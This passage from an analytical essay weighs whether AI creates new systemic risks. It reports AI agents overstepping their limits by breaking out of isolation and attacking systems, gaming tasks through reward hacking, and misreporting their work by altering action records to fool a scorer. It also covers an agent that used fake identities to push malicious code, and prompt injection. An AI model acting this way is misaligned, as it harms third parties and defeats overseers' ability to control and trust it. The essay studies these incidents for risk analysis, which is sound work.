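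A defender of the premise can fairly answer that OpenAI had left the main weakness in place, since supposedly isolated machines could still write to the same service. An inspector could have listed this weakness beforehand, but it was left off, and the agents found it in only about a day.

### Agents that organised themselves

An agent with an impossible task started the new message board late on 8 July by asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. The next morning, the founder met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing-time budget, and handed over its notes. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had taken on work that traced back to it.

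The agents also developed rules that let one agent claim a piece of work, tell others to hold off or veto a plan. After one of them accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 adopted digital signatures to prove who had written a message. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. But agents also overwrote one another's work, one allowed only 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, and by 13 July the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer.

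The closest older counterpart is a crowd, in which people do things together that few would do alone. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in. One noted that the attack was outside its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Crowds do not usually hand out assignments or keep minutes, however. American prisoners of war in North Vietnam are a closer match. Their guards kept many of them in separate cells, but the prisoners tapped messages, including orders, through the walls in a code that one of them remembered from his training. So isolated individuals have found a channel and built an organisation on it before. The prisoners had to teach each newcomer the code, though, whereas the agents often understood very terse messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because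 the agents were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks.

This is the best candidate for a new route. A cascade normally spreads along links that already exist. OpenAI had tried to keep these agents isolated from each other, so a fault in one should have stayed there, but the agents created links themselves. Relying on one model usually means many copies make the same mistake, but here it also helped the copies combine different discoveries. The component fault is partly new, but the overall pattern, a break-in by a coordinated group, is old.

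Nobody designed the agents' organisation, but OpenAI had unintentionally been teaching them to form it. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool. Its later review found that agents had sometimes improvised their own channels during training, and that the training had reinforced this. In one of the training runs behind the research model, serious cases, such as agents passing on data they should not have shared, rose sharply.

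### Cheating and deception

OpenAI's agents tried to get a passing score rather than demonstrate the skill OpenAI wanted, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the results, and any behaviour that led to a high score becomes more likely, including cheating. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post display a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this sort of behaviour increased over one of the training runs behind the research model.

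Employees also pursue a target at the expense of its purpose. In 2016, US regulators fined Wells Fargo because staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. Thousands of employees cheated in similar ways without a central plan, because they all faced the same targets. A badly chosen reward can therefore cause correlated misconduct in people as well as in copies of a model.

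Some Wells Fargo employees reported the practice to the bank's ethics hotline, but Wijk and colleagues found no agent at OpenAI that tried to alert a person, and between three and six that considered it. One agent refused to take part in the attack on the grounds that it was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data because it considered this manipulation, although the agents had already broken into the machine they would have sent the email from. The models had evidently learned some limits, but these restricted details of the attack far more often than they prevented it.

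*Incident Report*, published in August 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes agents that deceived people. The institute ran a simulated hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used software project. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it researched the volunteers who ran the project, invented several identities and used them to press one of the volunteers to accept the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The volunteer still refused to accept the code.

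The test conditions make these results hard to generalise. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that block dangerous requests. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. An error in some of the instructions also made the challenge look impossible without breaking the rules, although agents misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, so "ten runs in 122" is a poor estimate of how often other agents would do this. Unlike the agents at OpenAI, these agents did not break out of their test environment, and AISI stopped them within about an hour of noticing.

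People had used almost the same method before. In 2024, an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a file-compression program installed on many of the internet's servers. A contributor had spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust, while accounts that were probably fake pressed the maintainer to share control. The agent's effort lasted at most three days. If it had succeeded, the malicious code would have reached users through ordinary software updates, as the XZ Utils back door would have.

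The component's fault has a new origin, since it came from training rather than greed or fear of dismissal. But the route and the pattern are old, so this case supports the claim that AI amplifies existing risks, with speed as the main difference.

### Instructions in the wrong place

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to read letters from family doctors and book appointments. Someone adds a line to one letter telling the agent to put this patient first, and it does. The agent has treated text it was only supposed to read as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

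One of the agents in the AISI test tried to redirect other AI systems by planting instructions where they might pick them up and carry them out. Another form of redirection worked. An agent used public notes to invite others with the same challenge to cooperate and to explain how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

The message board at OpenAI provides stronger evidence that text can divert an agent from its task. OpenAI instructed each agent to solve one task in one way, but hundreds of them worked on something else because of messages from agents that had no authority over them. OpenAI lists these messages among the causes of the incident. Most of the senders were not trying to trick anyone, so the incident shows how easily text can redirect an agent, but not how often a deliberate trick would succeed.

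Fraud is the older counterpart. A forged letter can make a clerk release money, just as the false news from Dover made traders buy in 1814. Conventional software can also mistake data for commands. During the attack, Hugging Face's servers processed a dataset that an agent had prepared and carried out a command inside it. Programmers can usually repair such a flaw by separating data from commands. This is much harder with a language model, which receives both as text and must distinguish them by meaning.

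The fault in the component is therefore partly new, but the ways it can spread are familiar. A message that fools one copy of a model may fool many others, which is the usual danger of relying on a shared supplier. A misled agent could also write messages that mislead other agents, spreading the attack like a computer worm, but this did not happen in either incident.

### Behaviour under test and in use

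Institutions decide whether to trust a model largely by testing it before it is used. If the model behaves differently in use, a regulator may approve a model it would otherwise have banned. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road.

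The incidents of July 2026 show that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on its surroundings, although in this case the model seemed safer in customer use than in testing. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and tools that customers get. These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result. Even if the result is right, a low rate can still lead to many incidents. If agents attacked other systems in one task in ten under test and one in 1,000 in use, a company that gave them 10,000 such tasks would still have about ten attacks.

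Such a large drop also means that each approval covers only the conditions tested. A hospital that writes its own instructions for a model, or connects it to other tools, may be using a version whose behaviour nobody has measured.

The dangerous case is a model that behaves well in tests and badly in use, and neither incident is an example. AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. It could not establish when its agents had recognised that they were dealing with real people, or how far they had treated the situation as fiction. This makes it hard to predict what the same model would do in a setting it believed was real.

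The agents at OpenAI expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions, so they developed ways to make that record show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found such alterations in about 7% of the records they examined. All were small, obvious trials, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the scorer rather than people.

The investigation had a similar weakness. The records were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and once failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

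Volkswagen's engineers wrote code to cheat emissions tests, and an investigator could find it. A model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, so there may be no such code to find. That would be a new kind of component fault, but its effects would spread as Volkswagen's did, because one approval allows millions of copies to be used.

### Catalogues of new risks

Several researchers have catalogued the systemic risks of AI, and some claim to have found new ones. Uuk and colleagues sorted the risks in the 86 papers they reviewed into 13 categories. They used the EU AI Act's narrow definition of systemic risk, so any risk that meets it counts as new, or at least distinctive, by definition.

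Most of the 13 categories name something that AI could damage, such as democracy, the economy or the environment, rather than a route or trigger, and the same damage could happen in several ways. The discrimination category covers "the creation, perpetuation or exacerbation" of inequality, so like the grey cells in Cecchetti and colleagues' table, it does not distinguish new harm from old. The warfare category refers to AI amplifying the effects or failures of existing weapons. Another category includes harm to AI systems that might be able to suffer, which would be a new kind of victim but not a new route. Only "control", meaning AI that acts against human interests, resembles what happened at OpenAI.

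In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) studied groups of agents. They believe their study is the first to consider AI, systemic risk and interaction between agents together, but that does not mean the risks are new. They define emergent behaviour as system behaviour that nobody can deduce from the system's parts, which also describes what Perrow saw in nuclear plants.

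Researchers developed two imaginary scenarios, about an electricity network and a welfare system, and drew five patterns from them. In four of these, AI is a new trigger for an old kind of failure. Trading agents that follow one another are a familiar danger. Programs that keep electricity prices high without any agreement resemble firms that avoid undercutting their rivals, and erratic prices caused by many different traders existed before computers. In the welfare scenario, agents in effect give people social scores, although nobody has decided to introduce such a system, much as informal blacklists have done to tenants and workers.

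The fifth pattern is communication that agents develop by themselves. Darius and colleagues published their study in December 2025, and the agents at OpenAI began leaving each other notes five months later. This is the only one of the five patterns with a real, well-documented example here, and it is also the strongest candidate for a new route.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) bases its concern on a combination of properties rather than any single new one. An AI system could work in many fields, communicate quickly, use tools, carry out long plans and run in many places at once. The paper accepts that aircraft already crash, networks already suffer break-ins and financial algorithms can already amplify instability. It adds that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe is not evidence for the whole path. A combination of old properties can produce a new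 vulnerability, as borrowing and short-term funding do when a bank has both. But to show that AI does this, the paper would have to identify a failure that the combination makes possible and the separate properties do not.

### Failures that search for weaknesses

The argument from agency is that AI creates a new vulnerability because an agent can start a failure, change its approach when something blocks it, and look for weaknesses that nobody else has noticed. Earlier automation passed failures on. Robodebt's formula sent out wrong bills, and the selling program in the flash crash kept selling, but neither looked for a way around the people who tried to stop it.

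The agents at OpenAI did all three. The trouble began when agents received tasks they could not complete, without any attack from outside the company. After OpenAI repaired the store, the agents found another way to use it. They also discovered flaws in the store's software that its makers had not known about.

Many safeguards are designed for failures that occur at random. If a system has three independent safeguards that each miss one fault in 100, a random fault gets past all three about one time in a million. An agent that can work on one safeguard at a time, and keep its progress, needs an average of 100 attempts at each, or 300 altogether. With a message board, hundreds of agents could divide those attempts among themselves.

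Regulators who rely on a list of known weaknesses make a similar assumption, that failures will mostly follow the largest and most obvious paths, as they did in 2008. The list works less well if an AI inside the system is trying every path, including those too small or strange for anyone to list.

### Hackers and disloyal staff

Human adversaries already search for weaknesses and adapt. Burglars try one door after another, and the person behind the XZ Utils back door spent years looking for a way in. Banks have long planned for dishonest employees who know the rules well enough to get around them. On this view, a misbehaving AI agent is another intruder or disloyal insider, and organisations already know how to limit the damage either can do.

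This reply is right about the kind of weakness involved but less convincing about where organisations should look for it. A bank guards its vault because it knows who would want to rob it. The first agent that OpenAI caught trying to get past its controls, in May 2026, had been filling in a spreadsheet and could not open some files it needed. It was not working for an enemy and had nothing to gain except completing the task. An office that gives agents routine paperwork would therefore need to guard against a determined intruder, even if it has never had anything worth stealing.

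Human conspiracies are also fragile because people differ. If each of 700 conspirators independently had a 1% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that nobody would tell would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about one in 1,100. None of the AI agents told anyone. Some could see no way to reach a person, so their silence does not prove loyalty to the group. But the agents' decisions were not independent, because almost all of them ran on the same model, and whatever made one stay silent probably affected the rest.

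Punishment deters many employees who would otherwise steal or sabotage, but it is unclear what would deter an AI agent. On the message board, one agent told another to go ahead with a risky experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", meaning it would lose any chance of completing its task. The other agent decided to go ahead.

In other ways, agents are easier to control than people. Their operator can switch them all off at once, as OpenAI eventually did, and better training could improve every copy. Investigators can read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which no employer can do with its staff. These advantages help only if someone is monitoring the agents, and nobody at OpenAI was doing so for most of July.

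Neither incident caused systemic harm, so neither directly refutes the fourth premise. But they show how hard it is to list existing vulnerabilities in advance. An inspector could have listed a service shared by supposedly isolated machines, but probably not every small gap that a persistent agent might find. Every hospital, bank and government agency has such gaps, and if an agent caused serious harm through an unlisted one, that would be strong evidence against the premise.

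## How amplification can be measured

Testing the third premise, that AI makes harm through existing weaknesses more likely or more severe, requires comparing harm with and without AI. Banks and hospitals failed before AI, so no single disaster could establish that premise. One well-documented disaster could, however, refute the fourth premise, that AI's own faults cause systemic harm only through existing weaknesses.

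### What to compare

To measure amplification, researchers need a baseline of how much harm the same system would suffer without AI. For a hospital that buys diagnostic software, the baseline is how often its own doctors miss things without it. Researchers must also measure how much each institution uses AI. Counting the banks that "use AI" would treat a bank that drafts letters with it the same as one that lets it move cash. A better measure would cover which steps of a decision AI carries out, from sensing to execution, and in what share of cases.

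The outcome measure has to reflect the severity of failures as well as their number. Commercial aviation accidents fell from 54 in 2024 to 51 in 2025, but deaths rose from 244 to 394. According to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026), two crashes account for the increase.

For systemic risk, the outcome measure should also capture how failures spread. One candidate is R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. Investigators can estimate it by tracing which failures caused others. Suppose two groups of hospitals each have ten initial software faults a year. If R is 0.2 in one group and 0.8 in the other, they can expect about 12 and 50 total failures respectively, a difference that counting only the initial faults would miss.

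### Why the records fall short

Systemic failures, such as financial crises, are so rare that a decade without one is little evidence of whether AI has made them more frequent. Even airline accident data have this problem. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights and notes that a single accident moves the global figures.

Institutions don't adopt AI at random. A rich hospital may buy it early but would have had fewer errors anyway, which makes AI look safer than it is. A welfare agency may turn to AI because it cannot keep up with its claims, and its existing problems make AI look more dangerous than it is.

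Public collections of AI incidents don't record how many systems were in use, so they can't show how often incidents occur. Suppose a database lists 60 serious errors at hospitals with diagnostic AI and 20 at hospitals without it. AI looks three times as dangerous, but if 900 hospitals have the software and 100 do not, the rates are about 7 and 20 errors per 100 hospitals, and AI looks three times as safe. Uneven reporting can reverse the result again. If people report only a fifth of the errors at hospitals with AI, because the output looked normal, but four fifths of those at other hospitals, the true rates are about 33 and 25 per 100 hospitals.

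Near misses are seldom recorded. A nurse who notices that software has recommended the wrong dose will probably correct it without reporting it. Without records of such cases, a researcher sees only the failures that got through and cannot tell how many errors people caught.

### Splitting a loss into three parts

The share of failures that people catch is central to a formula proposed by Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*:

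Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure causes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. If harm never happens without a failure, the chance of harm is P(F) × P(H | F, A), and multiplying this by E[S | H] gives the expected loss.

Automation can push the first two terms in opposite directions:

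| | Without automation | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure per decision | 2% | 1% |
| Chance that a failure causes harm | 10% | 30% |
| Average severity | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected loss per decision | $2,000 | $3,000 |

If automation halves the number of failures but triples the chance that each one causes harm, the expected loss rises by half, yet a manager who checked only the software's accuracy would still have reason to buy it.

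Srivastava and Sah's own version excludes this example because it assumes that automation does not change how often the system fails. They acknowledge that this may be untrue, and the formula still works if P(F) also depends on A. That dependence could reverse the comparison in their illustration, in which a lender handles 1,000 loan applications a month, 3% of decisions fail and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With little human review, 85% of failures cause harm and the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. With more review, 15% cause harm and it loses $225,000. But if the system with little review failed in fewer than about 0.5% of decisions, the lender would lose less with it than with the reviewed system, even before counting the reviewers' wages.

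AI can also change severity. If it raises R from 0.5 to 0.8 and changes nothing else, the average cascade and the expected loss both become two and a half times as large. Expected loss doesn't distinguish between losing $1 million every year and losing $100 million once a century, though the difference matters to a regulator.

Srivastava and Sah measure the automation level, A, by scoring three features from 0 to 1 and taking the highest score. The features are how much authority the machine has, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect its failures. But slow detection and weak overrides are also reasons why failures cause harm, so if a study found more harm at higher values of A, that result would partly follow from how A is defined. The same circularity weakened Perrow's chart of accident-prone systems.

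### Knight Capital

Srivastava and Sah apply the formula to Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order-routing software cost the firm more than $460 million. The software followed fixed rules, so the case concerns automation rather than AI.

The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the failure. Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the router's features, Power Peg, in 2003, but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused the switch that had once turned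 on Power Peg, so when orders arrived on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old code, which kept sending orders to exchanges after the customers' orders had been filled. Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made those run the old code too.

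Srivastava and Sah put the loss at $440 million and use it to solve for the chance of failure:

| Term | Value they use | Where it comes from | What could estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 0.98 | Solving the equation | The share of Knight's software releases that went wrong |
| Chance that a failure causes harm | 0.9 | The automation level | The share of errors that staff failed to catch in time |
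| Average severity | $500 million | An assumed maximum exposure | Losses from many incidents |

The loss is the only measured figure, and it is a single loss rather than an average over many software releases. With the SEC's figure of $460 million, the same calculation gives a failure probability of 102%. The conclusion that failure was nearly certain therefore has no support. The settlement order describes one other loss in detail, of almost $7.5 million in October 2011, when Knight accidentally used test data in live trading. Two losses that differ by a factor of about 60 are not enough to estimate an average.

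The estimated benefit of better oversight is also a guess. Srivastava and Sah suggest that human approval of unusual orders and a switch to stop trading within five minutes would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, but this figure depends on a 15% chance of harm, which they assume. If Knight's losses had built up steadily, stopping after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. The switch would then have reduced the size of the harm, so its effect belongs in the severity term.

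The order is better evidence on oversight. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the disaster without slowing trading. It also wrote that automated trading "amplifies certain risks", because its speed can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. The Knight case supports this for a single firm. Knight's trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, but the failure did not spread through other brokers.

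### Safer generations of aircraft

Commercial aviation has become far safer as aircraft have become more automated. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jets into four generations:

| Generation and year of introduction | Main technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (1952) | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 (1964) | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
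| 3 (1980) | Electronic displays, navigation computers and terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 (1988) | Electronic flight controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

Each figure is a ten-year average, but they don't all cover the same decade. The first generation's figure dates from around 1981 and the second's from the 2000s, so much of the improvement could come from better training, regulation and safety culture, which Airbus also credits. The last two figures both cover 2016–2025, so they are easier to compare.

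Flight computers in fourth-generation aircraft limit how steeply or slowly a pilot can fly, to prevent loss of control. Airbus reports 91% fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight in these aircraft than in the third generation. If newer aircraft were safer only because richer airlines flew them, there would be less reason to expect such a large fall in the accidents this technology targets.

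Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison because its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It also left out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people that June, because investigators had not yet established the cause. At 2025 traffic levels, though, one more accident would add only about 0.005 to a ten-year average. The record is strong evidence that automation can lower risk, so the third premise cannot hold for all automation. But most crashes involve one aircraft, so a drop in crashes does not show that failures shared by a whole fleet have become rarer.

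### Testing collision avoidance

Aviation also has a way to study failures that are too rare to study by counting them. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system carried by aircraft, detects nearby planes and tells each crew to climb or descend. Between 1970 and 2025, jet traffic grew about eightfold while the risk of a mid-air collision per flight hour fell almost a hundredfold. Better air traffic control and training also contributed, so the trend does not show how much TCAS reduced the risk.

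Simulation can isolate the effect of TCAS, the collision avoidance system used on aircraft. Engineers generate thousands of close encounters between aircraft and run each one with and without the system. They count the collisions it fails to prevent and the ones it causes by sending a plane into danger. If 1,000 encounters would end in collision without TCAS, and with it 80 still do and 20 new collisions occur, the risk ratio is 100 divided by 1,000, or 0.1. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) used 500,000 simulated encounters to test a revised version of the software with different equipment and pilot responses. A count of real collisions could not separate the effects of these conditions, but a simulation can test only the kinds of encounter that its designers include.

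The benefit of TCAS depends on how pilots respond to its alerts. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, described five events in which a poor response had reduced safety and two in which an accurate response had greatly improved it. On 1 July 2002, before the bulletin came out, two planes collided over southern Germany and 71 people died. TCAS had instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed a controller's instruction to descend.

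More automation may help here. SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, reported that pilots often did not respond to the collision avoidance system TCAS exactly as its design assumed, and studied connecting the system to the autopilot. Airbus already does this on some aircraft. EUROCONTROL's *Safety benefits of ACAS in the future European ATM environment* (2009) estimated that fitting collision avoidance to small jets would almost halve those aircraft's collision risk.

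A newer system, ACAS Xa, is closer to AI because engineers used computer optimisation to derive its rules instead of writing them all by hand. According to the *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, it improved safety over TCAS by 16–24% when pilots followed its instructions and by about 47% when one pilot did not. It also gave about 60% fewer alerts, though it did slightly worse in some situations. This is evidence that a less transparent method can produce a safer system, but engineers can test a fixed set of rules much more thoroughly than an AI agent that chooses its own actions.

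Safety systems can also cause harm. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2025) lists a 2024 flight on which two people were seriously injured when the plane responded to a collision alert. A fair measure has to subtract such injuries from the benefit, just as the risk ratio includes the collisions that TCAS causes.

### The 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show most clearly that aircraft automation does not always make flying safer. MCAS, a program meant to make the plane safer to handle, pushed the nose down when a single sensor gave wrong readings. The first crash, of a Lion Air flight in October 2018, killed 189 people, more than half of the 303 who died in commercial jet accidents that year, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

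Boeing's *2025 Statistical Summary* lists 0.27 fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft per million departures for the MAX through 2025, compared with 0.08 for the previous 737 models. The MAX rate is based on only two crashes in about 7.4 million departures. At the older models' rate, the chance of at least two such crashes in that many departures would be about 12%.

The timing is much stronger evidence. Statista's *Number of commercial jet fatal hull loss accidents worldwide* notes that both crashes happened before the MAX had made a million departures. At the older models' rate, the chance of two crashes that early was less than one in 300. Investigators also traced both crashes to the same program, so they did not have to rely on the rate.

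Regulators grounded the plane, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how far it could push the nose down. Pilots also received new training. The MAX has since made more than six million departures without another fatal crash of this kind. At the original crash rate, there would have been more than 12. The plane still has MCAS, so the comparison suggests that the risk came from the system's design and the pilots' training rather than from automation itself.

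Airbus's accident statistics place the 737 MAX in generation 3 with other 737s, so they count the MAX crashes under older technology even though the MCAS software was new. Those crashes account for roughly a tenth of that generation's accident rate. The year an aircraft design appeared is a poor measure of how much authority its software has, and the year a hospital first bought AI would be a similarly poor measure of how much authority its AI has.

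### Trading in calm and stressed markets

Studies of automated trading can compare ordinary days with bad ones. They usually measure liquidity, which is how easily people can buy or sell without moving the price. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld, uses a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange began publishing price quotes automatically, which made it easier for programs to trade, but it introduced the change at different times for different stocks. The researchers could therefore compare stocks that had switched with stocks that had not. This avoids much of the bias that arises because people adopt automation where conditions already differ.

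One study found that automated trading improved liquidity, especially for large companies' shares. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. But share prices were mostly rising at the time, and the study left open whether the benefit would hold in a turbulent market.

*High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard et al., 2018) found that when one stock's price moved sharply, high-frequency traders on average took the other side of the trades, which helped absorb the pressure. When several stocks moved sharply at once, these traders took more liquidity than they supplied. The study found little evidence that they had caused the sharp movements.

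A market can therefore have fewer ordinary failures but get less help in rare ones, as Danielsson and Uthemann's conjecture about volatility predicts. The studies do not show that automation makes those rare episodes worse, because human dealers also withdraw when frightened. Many stopped answering their phones in the crash of October 1987. Showing amplification would require comparing programs with human dealers under similar stress, and few markets still have enough human dealers for that comparison.

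### Design, slack and oversight

Whether automation raises or lowers risk seems to depend on how people design it, how much slack the system has, and who can intervene. The MAX became safer after Boeing changed its software, a five-second pause helped end the flash crash, and a second check could have prevented Knight's loss. But people studied these cases because something went wrong, and after an accident it is usually easy to name a missing safeguard. A stronger test would be to record the safeguards at many institutions in advance and see which institutions later have serious failures.

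Aviation also shows that reducing ordinary failures need not mean accepting rare ones. Engineers can investigate a crash and change the design, and regulators can require every airline to adopt the change. An AI supplier can update its model everywhere much faster, but if it does so every month, each version may be replaced before anyone has used it enough to learn how it fails.

### The data that would settle it

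Srivastava and Sah estimate that a study would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, to have a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference in harm. Experts would have to rate how automated each system was and agree most of the time. The study would also need the size of each loss, the number of similar systems that had no incident, and logs of failures that people caught.

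To study systemic risk, researchers would also need to know which model and supplier were involved in each failure, how long people took to stop it, and which other institutions failed afterwards. Payment systems collapse far less often than diagnoses go wrong, so researchers would have to estimate R for collapses from smaller failures, supplemented with simulations and drills. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that AI risk modelling puts less emphasis on numbers than finance does, and maps step-by-step routes from a hazard to a disaster instead. Such maps could help researchers decide which small failures to count.

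Rules that apply only above a threshold could provide a fair comparison. If a bank requires human review of loans above $10,000, loans of $9,900 and $10,100 should be similar except for the review. A staggered rollout, like the one at the New York Stock Exchange, also provides a fair comparison. But both methods can miss systemic harm, because a failure at a bank that uses AI may spread to banks in the comparison group. Harm would then rise in both groups, and the difference between them would understate the effect. Comparing whole regions or markets would reduce this problem but leave far fewer cases to compare.

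No public collection appears to combine these data for AI. Srivastava and Sah note that the public AI Incident Database favours highly visible events and, like most such collections, does not record how automated a system was when it failed. Aviation has long had a confidential system through which crews report their own mistakes, while reporting in medical AI is less standardised. Much of the missing information probably exists in private records. A supplier knows how often customers use its model but may not know what happened to the patients. Each hospital knows its own patients' outcomes but not which other hospitals received the same wrong answer.

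## What the answer changes for safeguards

Economists who have studied the question don't conclude that regulators can simply strengthen existing safeguards if AI only amplifies old weaknesses, or that they must build some new ones if it creates new weaknesses. Danielsson and Uthemann trace AI-driven crises to the same weaknesses as earlier ones, but argue that current rules cannot effectively prevent or resolve them. Cecchetti and colleagues think that adjusting existing tools is probably enough, although they allow that AI may create new risks.

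AI can make an old safeguard fail by amplifying an existing risk, because every safeguard is designed around assumptions about how people or machines behave. Liquidity rules require banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to meet withdrawals by slow depositors. AI agents that move money in minutes could make those holdings inadequate, even though bank runs are an old weakness. An old safeguard can also work against a new weakness. A bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, covers a loss whether an AI agent or bad mortgages caused it.

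Regulators therefore need to ask what each safeguard assumes and whether AI has made that assumption false. Whether a weakness is new matters mainly because it affects how far regulators can rely on a list of known weaknesses. If AI agents can find weaknesses that nobody has listed, regulators have to rely more on measures that work whatever the weakness, such as capital, spare capacity and limits on what any program can access.

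### Two answers in finance

In a policy note based on their report, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues call new capital and liquidity requirements the most pressing task. Banks might need more capital if AI made cyber attacks more frequent, and a larger stock of liquid assets if it made runs faster. They also propose labels on investment funds whose strategies AI determines, and a review of how insider trading law applies to AI.

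Stricter liquidity requirements offer limited protection against bank runs. Suppose a bank with $100 billion in deposits must hold liquid assets worth 10% of them. To cover the loss of a quarter of its deposits in a day, which Silicon Valley Bank suffered, it would need another $15 billion in liquid assets. If it could have earned one percentage point more by lending that money, the change would cost it $150 million a year. Liquid assets worth a quarter of deposits would still not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, which expected to lose more than four fifths of its deposits within two days. A bank that held enough liquid assets to survive a run of that size could lend very little.

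Cecchetti and colleagues also limit their conclusion. They base it on developments up to the time of writing, and they say that the concentration of AI providers, the uniformity of models and more frequent cyber attacks may require "fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework". The first two are the main sources of interdependence, so their confidence in existing tools applies mostly to speed and borrowing.

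Danielsson and Uthemann want supervisors to have their own AI systems, linked directly to those of the banks. Supervisors now rely on long reports, data files and conversations with staff. With a direct link, a supervisor's system could query each bank's system on how it would respond to a proposed intervention, combine the answers, send the result back and repeat the query. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with people, but more slowly and with fewer rounds.

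Such a link might reveal a rush to sell before it happened. But sending the combined answers back would tell every bank's AI what the others planned, and in Danielsson and Uthemann's model, precise shared information makes an unnecessary run possible. Supervisors could keep the results to themselves, but would then learn less about how banks react to one another. Danielsson and Uthemann also suggest federated learning, in which banks train a model on their own data and share only the resulting parameters. This protects customers' privacy, but if every bank then uses the combined model, the banks' errors will become more alike.

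The proposed AI registry would be cheaper and less risky. Each institution would record the AI systems it uses in critical functions, so supervisors could see how many banks depend on the same model.

The two sets of proposals overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Cecchetti and colleagues also want supervisors to develop their own AI, so that they don't have to trust firms' assurances as they did with complex derivatives before 2007. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that public bodies will manage this alone and expect them to partner with private companies. If a supervisor rented the same model as the banks, it would miss the same risks they do when relying on it.

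### Automatic loans in a crisis

Central banks usually prefer to decide for themselves when to offer emergency help. Danielsson and Uthemann think this could be too slow, and propose lending facilities that start without human intervention. If the central bank commits in advance to step in after prices fall by a certain amount, AI systems have no incentive to pursue strategies that pay off only if prices fall further.

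A small addition to their model shows how this could work. With a crisis threshold of 0.6, a system with resilience of 0.5 fails. If the central bank automatically replaces withdrawals by up to 20% of investors, that system fails only if 70% of investors run, and the threshold drops to 0.4. If everyone knows that a system's resilience is 0.8, a facility covering more than 20% of investors would prevent a crisis even if every investor ran, so nobody would have a reason to run. Like deposit insurance, the facility might then prevent runs without paying out.

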